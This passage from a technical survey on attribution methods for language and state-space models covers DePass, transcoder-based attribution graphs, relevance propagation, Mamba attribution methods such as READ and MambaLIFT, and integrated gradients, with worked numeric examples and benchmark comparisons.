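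Softmax shares also depend on how finely the analyst divides the prompt. For "Catalonia belongs to the continent of", DePass gave the two pieces of "Catalonia" scores of 6.16 and 1.27, a total of 7.43. It gave the word a score of 6.38 when the word was treated as one part from the start. All the scores add up to about 26.2 either way.

### How well DePass scores predict removals

The main tests used two sets of prompts. Known_1000 contains facts to complete, such as "Audible.com is owned by". In the indirect object identification (IOI) prompts, one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model must supply the recipient's name. The baselines were three gradient methods (gradient times input, integrated gradients and a gradient version of SHAP) and three methods based on attention weights. Of the attention methods, one averages the weights over layers, one uses only the last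 layer, and one, called "rollout", multiplies attention patterns together across layers.

For each method, the team ranked the tokens of a prompt and deleted some of them. The measure was

|*p*(full prompt) − *p*(shortened prompt)| / *p*(full prompt)

where *p* is the probability of the correct answer. Comprehensiveness is this change after deleting the top-ranked tokens, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the change after deleting everything except the top-ranked tokens, so lower is better. Because of the absolute value, a deletion that makes the correct answer more likely counts the same as one that does damage.

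On a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, DePass had substantially higher comprehensiveness than all six baselines on both sets of prompts. The methods were close on sufficiency, though the attention methods did slightly better. The team suggests that most methods keep the few crucial tokens, and that attention methods also preserve more of the sentence's structure.

Jantsch and colleagues later tested DePass on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They replaced token embeddings with zeros instead of deleting tokens, and combined both kinds of test into one score where higher is better. On Known_1000, DePass scored 16.3, ahead of integrated gradients at 14.6 but behind last-layer attention at 19.6. On questions about a passage of text, it scored 59.2, slightly behind integrated gradients at 61.6. On film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words, it scored −15.8, well below the 1.5 for a random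 ranking. Jantsch and colleagues were promoting their own method, which came first on all three, but they had no obvious reason to favour last-layer attention over DePass. The advantage of DePass on factual prompts therefore seems to depend on the model and how tokens are removed.

DePass can also score heads and neurons. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, disabling the components it ranked highest reduced accuracy more than disabling those chosen by activation size or by attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the results of activation patching. Scoring all 11,008 neurons in one layer took 7 seconds, compared with 321 seconds for ablating them one by one. In the tests by Jantsch and colleagues, however, DePass took about as long as activation patching, with both taking around 90 minutes on the passage questions.

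Because each part is a vector, the target need not be a logit. *DePass* trained linear classifiers to recognise internal states associated with false statements, traced the "untruthful" signal back to tokens in the prompt and deleted those tokens. One Llama 2 model answered 57.5% of a set of factual questions correctly without a false statement in the prompt and 10.2% with one. Deleting the tokens that DePass identified raised accuracy to 43.1%, compared with 25.7% for an earlier method that deletes the tokens the classifier flags directly. DePass did better in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

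### Attribution graphs

A list of token or neuron scores doesn't show the intermediate steps of the computation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an interpretable feature is typically a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, which makes neurons poor units for describing those steps. They replaced MLP layers with transcoders, and Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic extended the approach to build what they call attribution graphs.

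Each feature in their cross-layer transcoder reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder is trained to reproduce the original MLP outputs with few active features. For an 18-layer research model, the largest version had 10 million features, with about 88 active at a time. When it replaced every MLP layer, the most likely next token matched the original model's on half of the test prompts. The researchers had excluded easy cases, but a 50% match is still too low for the replacement to explain the original model.

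For a given prompt, a "local replacement model" reproduces every activation and logit of the original model exactly. It freezes the attention patterns and the normalisation, and adds the transcoder's errors back as fixed vectors called error nodes. Its only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold at which each feature switches on.

The nodes of the graph are the active features, the token embeddings, the error nodes and the most likely output tokens. An edge from feature *s* to feature *t* has the weight

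*A* = *a*_s × Σ (writing vector of *s*)ᵀ *J* (reading vector of *t*)

where *a*_s is the activation of *s* and the sum runs over the layers that *s* writes to before *t* reads. The matrix *J* is the sum over all routes through the residual stream and the frozen heads. A step along the stream contributes the identity matrix, and a step through a head contributes the attention weight times the head's output-value matrix.

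Suppose a feature on an earlier token has an activation of 4 and the writing vector (1, 2). One head attends to that token with weight 0.5, and its output-value matrix turns (1, 2) into (2, 0). If the target feature's reading vector is (3, −1), the edge weight is 4 × 0.5 × (3 × 2 − 1 × 0) = 12. The weights of all the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input before the threshold.

A typical graph is too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues estimate how much each node influences the output through all paths together. They take the absolute values of the edges, rescale them so that the edges into each node sum to 1, and add up the products along every path. With *A* now standing for the whole rescaled matrix, the sum is

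*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

where *I* is the identity matrix. Removing the nodes with little influence typically makes a graph ten times smaller and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Unlike the edges, these influence scores are not exact contributions, since the absolute values remove all cancellation.

The edges are exact for the replacement model, but the original model may work differently. Ameisen and colleagues therefore ran three kinds of check on the original model. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn. A feature's influence score best predicted the change in output probabilities, followed by its direct edge to the output and then its activation. For pairs of features, the rank correlation between graph influence and the measured effect on the later feature was 0.72. They also perturbed the original and replacement models in the same way.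 One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

These checks are easier to pass than they seem, because the researchers also kept attention frozen in the original model. As they acknowledge, this nearly guarantees that removing a feature will have the predicted effect on the features it connects to directly. The effects on features further along are more informative. When they reversed the features for the final digit of 36 in "36+59=", the features for the sum's last digit weakened, those for its approximate size mostly remained, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. In many such experiments, setting a feature to zero did not change the answer, so they set it to a negative multiple of its normal value.

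Frozen attention also leaves out why the model attended to particular positions. When a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off at "Aunt", induction heads can predict "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but omits the matching "Aunt" that caused the heads to attend there. DePass has the same limitation. Attention scores depend on pairs of positions, so explaining them would require a score for every pair of parts.

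Error nodes also limit tracing, because they have no inputs to trace back to. On a prompt that asked for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the origin of the model's refusal.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also divides a logit among a network's parts, but it works backwards. The output starts with "relevance" equal to the logit, and each layer passes its relevance down to its inputs. In a linear layer, output *j* has the value *z*ⱼ = Σᵢ *z*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ, and the basic rule divides its relevance in proportion to the terms of this sum:

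*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ / *z*ⱼ) *R*ⱼ

Transformers need additional rules for their nonlinear parts. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, collect the standard ones.

| Part | Rule | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | LN rule | Freeze the scale |
| Attention | AH rule | Freeze the attention weights |
| GELU or SiLU activation | Identity rule | Freeze the gate, so that the input receives all the relevance |
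| Product of two signals | Half rule | Give each factor half of the relevance |

The normalisation and attention rules come from Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, who wanted to repair gradient times input. They proved that when gradient times input passes back through a normalisation layer, the total relevance shrinks to a fraction

1 − Var / (ε + Var)

of what it was. Here Var is the variance of the layer's input and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, only about 0.001% remains. The total of gradient times input measures how the output responds when all the inputs grow by the same percentage, and normalisation is designed to cancel exactly that kind of change. Attention also breaks the total, because a token affects a head's output both through its value and through the attention weights.

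Once the scales, attention weights and gates are frozen, the basic LRP rule gives the same scores as gradient times input. To see why, let *g*ⱼ be the derivative of the logit with respect to *z*ⱼ in the frozen network, and suppose that *R*ⱼ = *z*ⱼ*g*ⱼ at some layer. One step back, the basic rule gives

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ / *z*ⱼ) *z*ⱼ*g*ⱼ = *z*ᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*g*ⱼ

By the chain rule, the last sum is the derivative with respect to *z*ᵢ, so the relation holds at the earlier layer too. It holds at the output, where the relevance is the logit and the derivative is 1, so it holds at every layer. In practice, Ali and colleagues mark the frozen factors as constants and run ordinary gradient times input, rather than programming the rules.

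Closed-form and gradient attribution therefore overlap, and several methods in this section are gradient times input with different quantities held constant. Direct logit attribution treats the outputs of all the other layers as constants. The edge weights in an attribution graph are derivatives times activations, with the attention, the normalisation and the original MLP outputs frozen. DePass is also gradient times input if its neurons have no biases and it uses proportional shares rather than softmax shares, because dividing an activation in proportion to its inputs is the identity rule.

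The choice of constants can make a large difference. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues estimated the effects of patching MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, replacing ordinary gradients with LRP coefficients raised the correlation with the true effects from 0.006 to 0.956.

Some LRP variants differ from gradient times input on the frozen network. One adds a small constant to the denominator to reduce noise, and another gives extra weight to positive contributions. Biases don't affect the equivalence, but they absorb some of the relevance. Arras and colleagues note that the input scores therefore add up to the logit only if every bias is zero.

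When a model multiplies two signals, algebra doesn't determine how to split credit for the product between them. If the factors are 2 and 3, ordinary gradient times input gives 6 to each, for a total of 12, which is double the true product. The half rule gives 3 to each, while freezing one factor gives all 6 to the other. This happens in every MLP layer of a Llama model, where each neuron multiplies a gate signal by a content signal. Golden freezes the gate, so the content signal gets all the credit.

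Jantsch and colleagues varied how they divided weight between content and control signals, where control includes the queries and keys that set the attention weights. On Known_1000, token scores were most faithful when content received 50–70% of the weight, while component scores were most faithful when it received about 20%.

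## How are recurrent and state-space models attributed from their dynamics?

A recurrent network carries information forward only in its state, a fixed-size set of numbers that it updates at each step, whereas a transformer can attend to any earlier token. Attributing a recurrent network's output means working out how much of each input remains in the final state. If each update is linear in the state, we can calculate this with algebra.

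### Unrolling a recurrence

Take a state that is a single number, starts at zero and follows the rule

*h*_t = *a*_t *h*_(t−1) + *b*_t *u*_t

Here *u*_t is the input at step *t*, *b*_t scales what that input adds, and the decay *a*_t is the fraction of the old state that survives. Substituting each step into the next gives the state after the last step, *T*:

*h*_T = Σ_s (*a*_(s+1) × … × *a*_T) *b*_s *u*_s

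Each input's term is the amount it injected multiplied by every later decay factor. In this example, three inputs inject 2, 1 and 3, with *a*₂ = 0.5 and *a*₃ = 0.8.

| Input | Injects | Later decays | Contribution to the final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Second | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Third | 3 | none | 3 |
| Total | | | 4.6 |

If the decays are constants, these scores predict every removal exactly, including removals of several inputs at once.

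Now let *a*₂ depend on the second input, so that it is 0.5 when the input is present and 1 when it is removed. Removing the second input subtracts its 0.8 from the state but raises the first input's contribution from 0.8 to 2 × 1 × 0.8 = 1.6. The final state is still 4.6, so removing the second input has no effect even though its score is 0.8. If we instead delete only the injection and hold *a*₂ at 0.5, the state falls by 0.8, as the score predicts.

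Networks of this kind are common. *Mamba* (2023), the paper that introduced the best-known state-space model, proves that its recurrence reduces in the simplest case to

*h*_t = (1 − *g*_t) *h*_(t−1) + *g*_t *x*_t

where the gate *g*_t is a number between 0 and 1 computed from the input *x*_t. The same input therefore controls both what the state gains and what it forgets. In the example, a second input of 2 with a gate of 0.5 would inject 1 and halve the old state. The old state was also 2, so the input replaced half of it with an identical value.

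Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, had already unrolled two older gated networks, the GRU and the LSTM, to score the words in a text. They rejected the simpler method of crediting each word with the change in the state when the network reads it. In the example, that method would give 2, 0 and 2.6, which also add up to 4.6 but ignore how much of the first input the network later forgets. The sum in their own method is exact for a GRU and approximate for an LSTM, which applies another nonlinear function between its memory and its output. In both networks, the gates also depend on the previous state, so an earlier word can affect how much credit a later word receives.

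### Selective state-space models

State-space models use a linear recurrence so that the computation needed to process a sequence grows in proportion to its length, rather than with the square of its length as in standard attention. Early versions used the same decay and injection weights at every step. Mamba is "selective", meaning it computes these weights from the current input. Several released language models use Mamba layers, and some, such as Jamba, combine them with attention (*A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026)).

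At each step, a Mamba layer computes a step size Δ and two vectors, *B* and *C*. Each channel of the input has its own small state, for which

- the decay is exp(Δ*A*), where *A* is a learned negative number for each entry of the state
- the injection is Δ*B* times the input
- the output is the dot product of *C* with the state.

With a larger step size, the layer gives more weight to the current input and retains less of its old state. With *A* = −1, a step size of 0.1 keeps 90% of the old state and a step size of 2 keeps 14%.

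This recurrence is known as the scan. Before it, the block uses a short convolution to mix each token with the few tokens before it, then applies a SiLU function. After the scan, the block multiplies the result by a gate, *z*, and adds it to the residual stream.

For a given input, Δ, *B* and *C* have known values, and freezing them makes the scan linear, just as freezing the attention pattern does for an attention head. In *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) wrote the unrolled scan as a matrix that shows how much each position contributes to each later one. It resembles an attention pattern, although its rows need not sum to one. Every channel has its own matrices, so a Mamba model has about a thousand times as many as a transformer.

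The matrices cover only the scan. In *LaTIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) tried to split the output of a whole block among the tokens. The SiLU function makes this difficult because it acts after the convolution has mixed several tokens. If two tokens contribute 2 and −2, SiLU of their sum is 0, but SiLU applied to each separately gives 1.76 and −0.24, a total of 1.52. LaTIM's attributions include this error. When they removed SiLU and retrained a 370-million-parameter model, the error fell to zero and translation quality hardly changed.

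LaTIM was tested on small models trained to copy a string, where each output token should depend on its counterpart in the source. On Mamba-2, a later version of the architecture, the best LaTIM variant separated the expected token pairs from the others with an area under the curve of 0.98, compared with 0.79 for the hidden attention matrices. This test checks whether the attributions match how the task should work, but it does not measure what happens when tokens are removed.

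In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) adapted relevance propagation to the whole network. They froze Δ, *B*, *C* and the gate inside SiLU, applied the half rule where the block multiplies the scan's output by *z*, and then computed gradient times input. They tested the scores by removing inputs in order of relevance and comparing the effect with removal in the reverse order. On an image classifier, MambaLRP scored 4.72, compared with 1.22 for integrated gradients and about zero for ordinary gradient times input.

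Most of this advantage came from freezing the dynamics. Passing ordinary gradients through them instead lowered the score from 4.72 to 0.14, although frozen decays can also give misleading attributions, as the worked example shows. The treatment of *z* mattered less, since freezing it, so that the scan received all the credit, lowered the score to 3.59.

### READ: from the state to the logit

*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty et al., 2026) unrolls the scan in a family of video classifiers called VideoMamba. These models split each frame into patches, treat each patch as a token, and add a class token whose final vector determines the label. Each block scans the sequence in both directions. The class token comes first in the forward scan, before any of the video, and last in the backward scan, when the state has accumulated the whole video.

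READ therefore needs to unroll only the backward scan, and only at the class token. The contribution of scan position *s* to the state there is

*q*_s = (product of all later decays) × Δ_s *B*_s *u*_s

These contributions add up exactly to the state. Their dot products with the class token's *C* add up to the scan's output, apart from a direct term that bypasses the state. These dot products correspond to one row of the hidden attention matrix. For a 16-frame video, the full matrices for a single block would take 56 GB.

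To turn the contributions into a class score, READ multiplies them by the class token's gate *z*, applies the block's output matrix and takes the dot product with a vector called the readout direction. It then sums the scores across blocks. The sum is only a first-order approximation, because later blocks transform the outputs of earlier ones. Like direct logit attribution, READ counts only the direct path to the output. It also attributes to each patch everything at that patch's position, even though after the first block the position also holds information from other patches.

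An obvious readout direction is the class's row in the classifier's weight matrix. The scores then reproduce the value of the logit, but they can misidentify what would change it, because the stream is normalised before the classifier is applied and the logit therefore depends on the stream's direction but not its length.

For example, suppose two blocks each write (3, 4) to the stream, the classifier row is (1, 0), and the logit is the dot product of this row and the stream, divided by the stream's length. The stream is (6, 8), its length is 10, and the logit is 0.6. Attribution through the classifier row assigns each block 3/10 = 0.3. But removing either block leaves (3, 4), whose length is 5, so the logit is still 0.6.

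The gradient of the logit corrects this by subtracting the part of the classifier row that is parallel to the stream:

(1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

The dot product of this direction with (3, 4) is 0, so neither block gets any credit. In VideoMamba, the subtracted part was 32–44% as long as the readout direction.

A gradient at the final state is accurate only for small changes, but the median block moved the stream by 24% of its length, and the first block moved it by 97%. READ therefore averages the gradient along the straight line between the stream before and after each block. This is integrated gradients through the final normalisation alone, and it needs no extra run of the model. With the averaged gradient, the blocks' contributions add up to the change in the normalised logit from the first block to the last.

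Trędowicz and colleagues scored how well the maps ranked patches within each frame, on a scale explained below. Replacing the classifier row with the averaged gradient raised the score modestly, from 0.396 to 0.433 on one dataset and from 0.348 to 0.364 on another.

READ's final maps also include several adjustments, so their scores are not exact, unlike the state decomposition. The method shifts credit back to the patches that the convolution mixed, keeps only the 96 most heavily weighted channels in each block, and shrinks scores where blocks or channels disagree. For frame scores, it also partly corrects for how easily anything at the frame's position could reach the class token.

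### How READ compares with other methods

Trędowicz and colleagues compared READ with MambaLRP, integrated gradients and Layer-CAM, which combines a layer's activations with its gradients. They used three video datasets: Something-Something V2 (labeled by how objects are handled), Kinetics-400 (human actions) and COIN (instructional videos). Only 706 of the COIN test videos were still available online.

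They restored the parts of a blanked-out video in rank order, starting with the highest, and separately deleted parts of the full video in the same order. The score is the area under the class-probability curve for restoration minus the area for deletion, so higher is better. The table gives results for the middle-sized of three models, with rankings of whole frames, of patches within each frame, and of all patches in the video together.

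| Ranked parts | Dataset | Layer-CAM | Integrated gradients | MambaLRP | READ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames | Something-Something | 0.095 | 0.081 | **0.184** | 0.154 |
| Frames | Kinetics-400 | 0.049 | 0.074 | 0.139 | **0.144** |
| Frames | COIN | 0.063 | 0.138 | 0.253 | **0.298** |
| Patches within frames | Something-Something | 0.281 | 0.205 | **0.451** | 0.364 |
| Patches within frames | Kinetics-400 | 0.241 | 0.236 | **0.536** | 0.433 |
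| Patches within frames | COIN | 0.209 | 0.250 | **0.564** | 0.467 |
| All patches | Something-Something | 0.302 | 0.217 | **0.474** | 0.390 |
| All patches | Kinetics-400 | 0.258 | 0.245 | **0.547** | 0.452 |
| All patches | COIN | 0.243 | 0.265 | **0.610** | 0.547 |

MambaLRP and READ, which both follow the structure of the scan, clearly beat the two general methods. MambaLRP beat READ in seven of the nine comparisons, including every one that involved choosing patches. READ was better at choosing frames on Kinetics-400 and COIN. This was also true for the largest model, but on the smallest model MambaLRP was better on both datasets.

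READ's advantage on frames may come from the order of the scan. The first frame enters the backward scan just before the class token, so its contribution has had the least time to decay. On Kinetics-400, MambaLRP ranked the first frame highest in 67% of clips and READ in 28%, compared with 6% expected by chance. Trędowicz and colleagues regard this preference as a bias, but a model might really depend more on a frame whose contribution has decayed less. On Something-Something, MambaLRP ranked the first frame highest in 36% of clips and READ in 7%, yet MambaLRP's frame rankings were more faithful.

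READ has a clearer advantage in memory use. On the largest model, an ordinary forward pass took 37 milliseconds and used 0.51 GB, and each attribution method added the following time and memory.

| Method | Extra time (ms) | Extra memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-CAM | 194 | 5.67 |
| Integrated gradients, 16 steps | 2,017 | 5.47 |
| MambaLRP, released code | 19,807 | 6.08 |
| MambaLRP, optimised code | 143 | 7.01 |
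| READ | 125 | 3.47 |
| READ, one block at a time | 172 | 0.06 |

MambaLRP needs a backward pass, so it must store activations from every block. READ can discard each block's values before it moves to the next. For long videos, this memory saving could determine which method is usable, but READ and optimised MambaLRP differ little in speed.

### What the gate carries

READ treats the gate *z* as a fixed scaling factor. To check this choice, Trędowicz and colleagues ran the model on one clip while holding some of its internal quantities at their values from another clip. They tested 40 pairs of clips from Something-Something and 40 from Kinetics-400.

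When only the gate *z* came from clip A, the model predicted A's class for 88% of the pairs on the first dataset and 92% on the second. When the selective dynamics (Δ, *B* and *C*) came from A but *z* did not, the model predicted A's class for 2% and 0%. The predicted class therefore depended on the gate rather than the selective dynamics.

The dynamics still mattered. With Δ, *B* and *C* from clip A, the logits no longer resembled clip B's either, and the correlation between the two fell from 1 to about 0.3. Changing Δ alone lowered the correlation nearly as much. The scan needs step sizes that fit its content, even though the step sizes alone do not determine the class.

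Trędowicz and colleagues conclude that READ keeps the decisive part of the block, because the frozen *z* remains in its formula. But READ does not trace how the video produced *z*, so it gives a patch no credit for changing the prediction through the gate. MambaLRP sends half of the relevance back through the gate, which may help explain why it chooses patches better. In MambaLRP's own ablation, freezing the gate lowered the score, which is consistent with this explanation.

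### MambaLIFT: giving the dynamics credit

Attribution methods can account for an input-dependent decay by giving it a share of the credit. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) does this for VMamba, an image classifier that scans patches in four directions. The tested versions have no output gate. The method explains the difference between the logits on an image and a reference image, and tracks how much every internal quantity changes between the two.

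When *y* = *ab*, with reference values *a*⁰ and *b*⁰ and changes Δ*a* and Δ*b*, the change in *y* is

Δ*y* = *b*⁰Δ*a* + *a*⁰Δ*b* + Δ*a*Δ*b*

The first term belongs to *a* and the second to *b*. The third exists only because both changed, and the two-factor rule splits it equally between them.

This changes the scores in the recurrence example. The reference is now the absence of all three inputs, with *a*₃ kept at 0.8. At the second step, the old state changes from 0 in the reference to 2, and the decay *a*₂ changes from 1 to 0.5. The old state's share is 1 × 2 + ½ × (2 × −0.5) = 1.5, which is credited to the first input. The decay's share is 0 × −0.5 + ½ × (2 × −0.5) = −0.5, which is credited to the second. Adding the second input's injection of 1 brings its total to 0.5. After the last decay, the three scores are 1.2, 0.4 and 3, which again add up to 4.6.

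The second input's score of 0.4 is halfway between its effect when the first input is present (0) and its effect when the first is absent (0.8). This is closer to the removal effect of 0 than the original score of 0.8 was, but it still doesn't match it.

The injection Δ*Bu* is a product of three input-dependent quantities. The three-factor rule gives each factor its own first-order term, half of each interaction it has with one other factor, and a third of the interaction among all three. If the factors change from (1, 1, 1) to (2, 3, 4), the product rises by 23, and the rule assigns 5.5 to the first factor, 8 to the second and 9.5 to the third. Both rules match Shapley values, which share credit by averaging over every order in which the factors could change. The match holds for each product but not for the network as a whole.

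Kakati and Puhan checked completeness throughout the network by recomputing the models at high precision and comparing the total relevance with its target at 138 points in the smaller model and 194 in the larger. The worst relative error was about two parts in a quadrillion. The final scores matched the logit difference in the original models to about one part in ten million. MambaLRP's scores differed from the logit by a median of 31% on the smaller model and 19% on the larger, partly because biases absorb relevance in LRP but cancel in a difference from a reference.

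The audit could not catch every mistake. Kakati and Puhan deliberately introduced four programming errors, including an incorrect derivative for SiLU, and the scores still added up perfectly with that error in place. A separate test revealed it by checking that the method approaches the ordinary gradient as the reference approaches the image.

The scores also varied widely even when completeness held. Replacing the midpoint decay with its reference value when passing credit back through time kept the total exact, but the new map had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the original. Changing the reference from the mean colour to black gave a correlation of 0.11.

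### Pixel removal and mechanism removal

To test the maps, Kakati and Puhan replaced pixels in 1,000 held-out images with the mean colour, starting with either the most or the least relevant pixels. They scored each method by the difference between the areas under the two logit curves.

| Method | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, mean-colour reference | 0.42 | 0.49 |
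| Integrated gradients, noise references | 2.54 | 2.68 |
| MambaLRP | 3.88 | 3.72 |
| MambaLIFT, noise references | 4.16 | 3.81 |

MambaLIFT's lead over MambaLRP was statistically significant on both models but small on the larger one. The lead nearly disappeared when pixels were replaced with blurred ones. In that test, MambaLIFT met a preset standard for being no worse than MambaLRP on the smaller model, and the two methods were equivalent on the larger model.

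Both methods use a convolution rule that gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the output, and this choice mattered more than how they treated the scan. On the smaller model, tested on a separate set of tuning images, switching the rule off lowered MambaLIFT's score from 4.10 to 2.79 and MambaLRP's from 3.85 to 1.89. The pixel results are therefore weak evidence of whether the two- and three-factor rules divide credit correctly.

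Kakati and Puhan tested that more directly on the smaller model. MambaLIFT gives each block separate scores for its mechanisms, such as the content that enters the state, the selection variables Δ, *B* and *C*, and the memory carried between steps. The researchers reset one mechanism in one block to its reference values, let the rest of the network recompute, and measured the drop in the logit. They compared these drops with the scores.

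The rank correlation between scores and effects was 0.29 for the content that enters the state, −0.09 for the selection variables and −0.11 for memory. A programming error is unlikely to explain the low correlations, since scores and effects agreed to within 0.14% when the reference was extremely close to the image. The disagreement appeared when the changes were large enough for the mechanisms to interact. The effect of resetting a block's whole scan branch differed by 0.54 to 0.93 logits from the sum of the effects of resetting its content, selection variables and direct path separately. The full difference between image and reference averaged about 8.9 logits.

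The mismatch was clearest for memory. With noise references, MambaLIFT attributed 30% of the logit difference to information carried from one scan step to the next. If that were the effect of memory, blocking it everywhere should have lowered the logit by 30% of the difference, but the logit rose by 29% of it. With the mean colour as the reference, the attributed share was 10% and the logit rose by 25%. The logit fell only with a blurred reference, by 15%, when the attributed share was 56%. Scores that add up exactly can therefore get even the direction of an intervention's effect wrong, although blocking memory would not meet the validity condition of Madsen and colleagues.

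## What do gradients and integrated gradients compute?

An ordinary gradient holds no part of the model fixed, but it describes only the effect of tiny changes to the input. An analyst has to extrapolate from it to predict the effect of removing part of the input.

### Gradient times input as an estimate of removal

If input *x*ᵢ changes by a small amount, the output changes by about that amount times the derivative ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ. This is the first-order Taylor approximation. Setting *x*ᵢ to zero changes it by −*x*ᵢ, so the approximation predicts that

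*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with *x*ᵢ set to 0) ≈ *x*ᵢ × ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ

Gradient times input, *x*ᵢ ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ, estimates how much the output falls when *x*ᵢ is set to zero and the other inputs stay fixed. For a nonzero baseline *x*′, the gradient is multiplied by *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ instead of *x*ᵢ. The estimate is exact if the output is linear in *x*ᵢ between the input and the baseline. Otherwise, for a zero baseline, the error is at most half of *x*ᵢ² times the largest absolute second derivative with respect to *x*ᵢ over that range. For example, if *f* = *x*² and *x* = 3, the gradient is 6 and the estimate is 18, but the output falls by only 9.

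The estimate can also miss an effect completely. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example *f* = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), which rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and then saturates, meaning it stays flat. At *x* = 2 the slope is zero, so gradient times input is zero, although setting *x* to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients avoid this problem by taking the gradient at every point on the straight line from the baseline to the input:

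IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ (*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) dα

In the saturation example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average slope is 0.5, and 0.5 × 2 gives the correct score of 1.

The scores are complete because of the chain rule. As α increases, every input moves towards its final value at once, and the output changes at the rate

Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ

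Integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change in output, *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′). Integrating each term separately gives the scores, so they must add up to the same number.

The proof requires derivatives to exist almost everywhere on the line from the baseline to the input. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, point out that integrated gradients gives no scores for max(*x*₁, *x*₂) at (1, 1) with a zero baseline. The two inputs are equal at every point on that line, and the derivatives of max do not exist where its inputs are equal.

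Analysts approximate the integral by averaging the gradient at a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues estimate that this takes 20 to 300 gradient calls, each of which requires a forward and a backward pass. If the scores don't add up to the change in output, the analyst needs more points.

The function *f* = *x*₁²*x*₂ shows how the methods differ when inputs multiply each other. Its output is 18 at (3, 2) and 0 at the zero baseline.

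| Method | Score of *x*₁ | Score of *x*₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 36 | 18 | 54 |
| Single-input ablation | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| Integrated gradients | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Shapley values | 9 | 9 | 18 |

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that integrated gradients always divide such a product in proportion to the exponents, here 2 to 1, while Shapley values divide it equally. They consider the proportional split more equitable. Neither complete method predicts the effect of removing one input, which is 18 for either input.

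### The axioms behind the straight line

Sundararajan and colleagues defended integrated gradients with axioms instead of experiments, because no empirical test they could think of isolated errors in the attribution method. They relied on five properties:

- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.
- Dummy: an input that the function ignores gets a score of zero.
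- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their scores.
- Completeness: the scores add up to the change in output.
- Symmetry: two interchangeable inputs with equal values and equal baselines get equal scores.

They claimed that only "path methods", which integrate gradients along some path from the baseline to the input, satisfy the first four axioms, and that the straight line is the only path that also satisfies symmetry.

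The choice of path can greatly change the scores. For min(*x*₁, *x*₂) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, *x*₁ is always the smaller input along the straight line, so it gets the full score of 1 and *x*₂ gets 0. If *x*₁ moves first, the output rises only when *x*₂ moves, so *x*₂ gets the full score. Shapley values average over both orders and give each input a half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that a preference among these results is "somewhat subjective". The straight line is misleading here for a user who wants to predict the effect of removing an input, because removing *x*₂ alone takes the output from 1 to 0.

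Both steps of the uniqueness claim have gaps. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, traced the first step to an economics theorem about sharing the cost of a project, where extra demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall, so paths that double back also satisfy the four axioms. Lundstrom and colleagues closed this gap by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, under which no input may get a negative score if moving inputs from the baseline towards their actual values never lowers the output. For smooth models, this leaves only attributions along paths on which no input reverses direction, and averages of such attributions. Shapley values are one of these averages.

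The second step failed because the symmetry axiom does not constrain inputs with different values. As Lundstrom and Razaviyayn recount, Lerma and Lucas found paths that are straight whenever the axiom applies and bend elsewhere. Adding an axiom that scores must not change when an input changes units, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius, rules out these paths. The straight line is then the only single path without reversals that satisfies the axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also give other sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients, but they doubt that one method is best for every purpose.

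The axioms don't determine which baseline to use. With a black image as the baseline, every black pixel gets a score of zero because the factor *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ is zero, even when the black pixels belong to the object being classified, such as a blackbird. Averaging the scores over several baselines reduces this problem. The scores then add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for the baselines.

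Implementation invariance is also a questionable requirement when the goal is to understand a mechanism. Two networks may compute the same function through different internal steps, and someone studying those steps wants the attribution scores to differ. Sundararajan and colleagues object to relevance propagation because it can give two such networks different scores.

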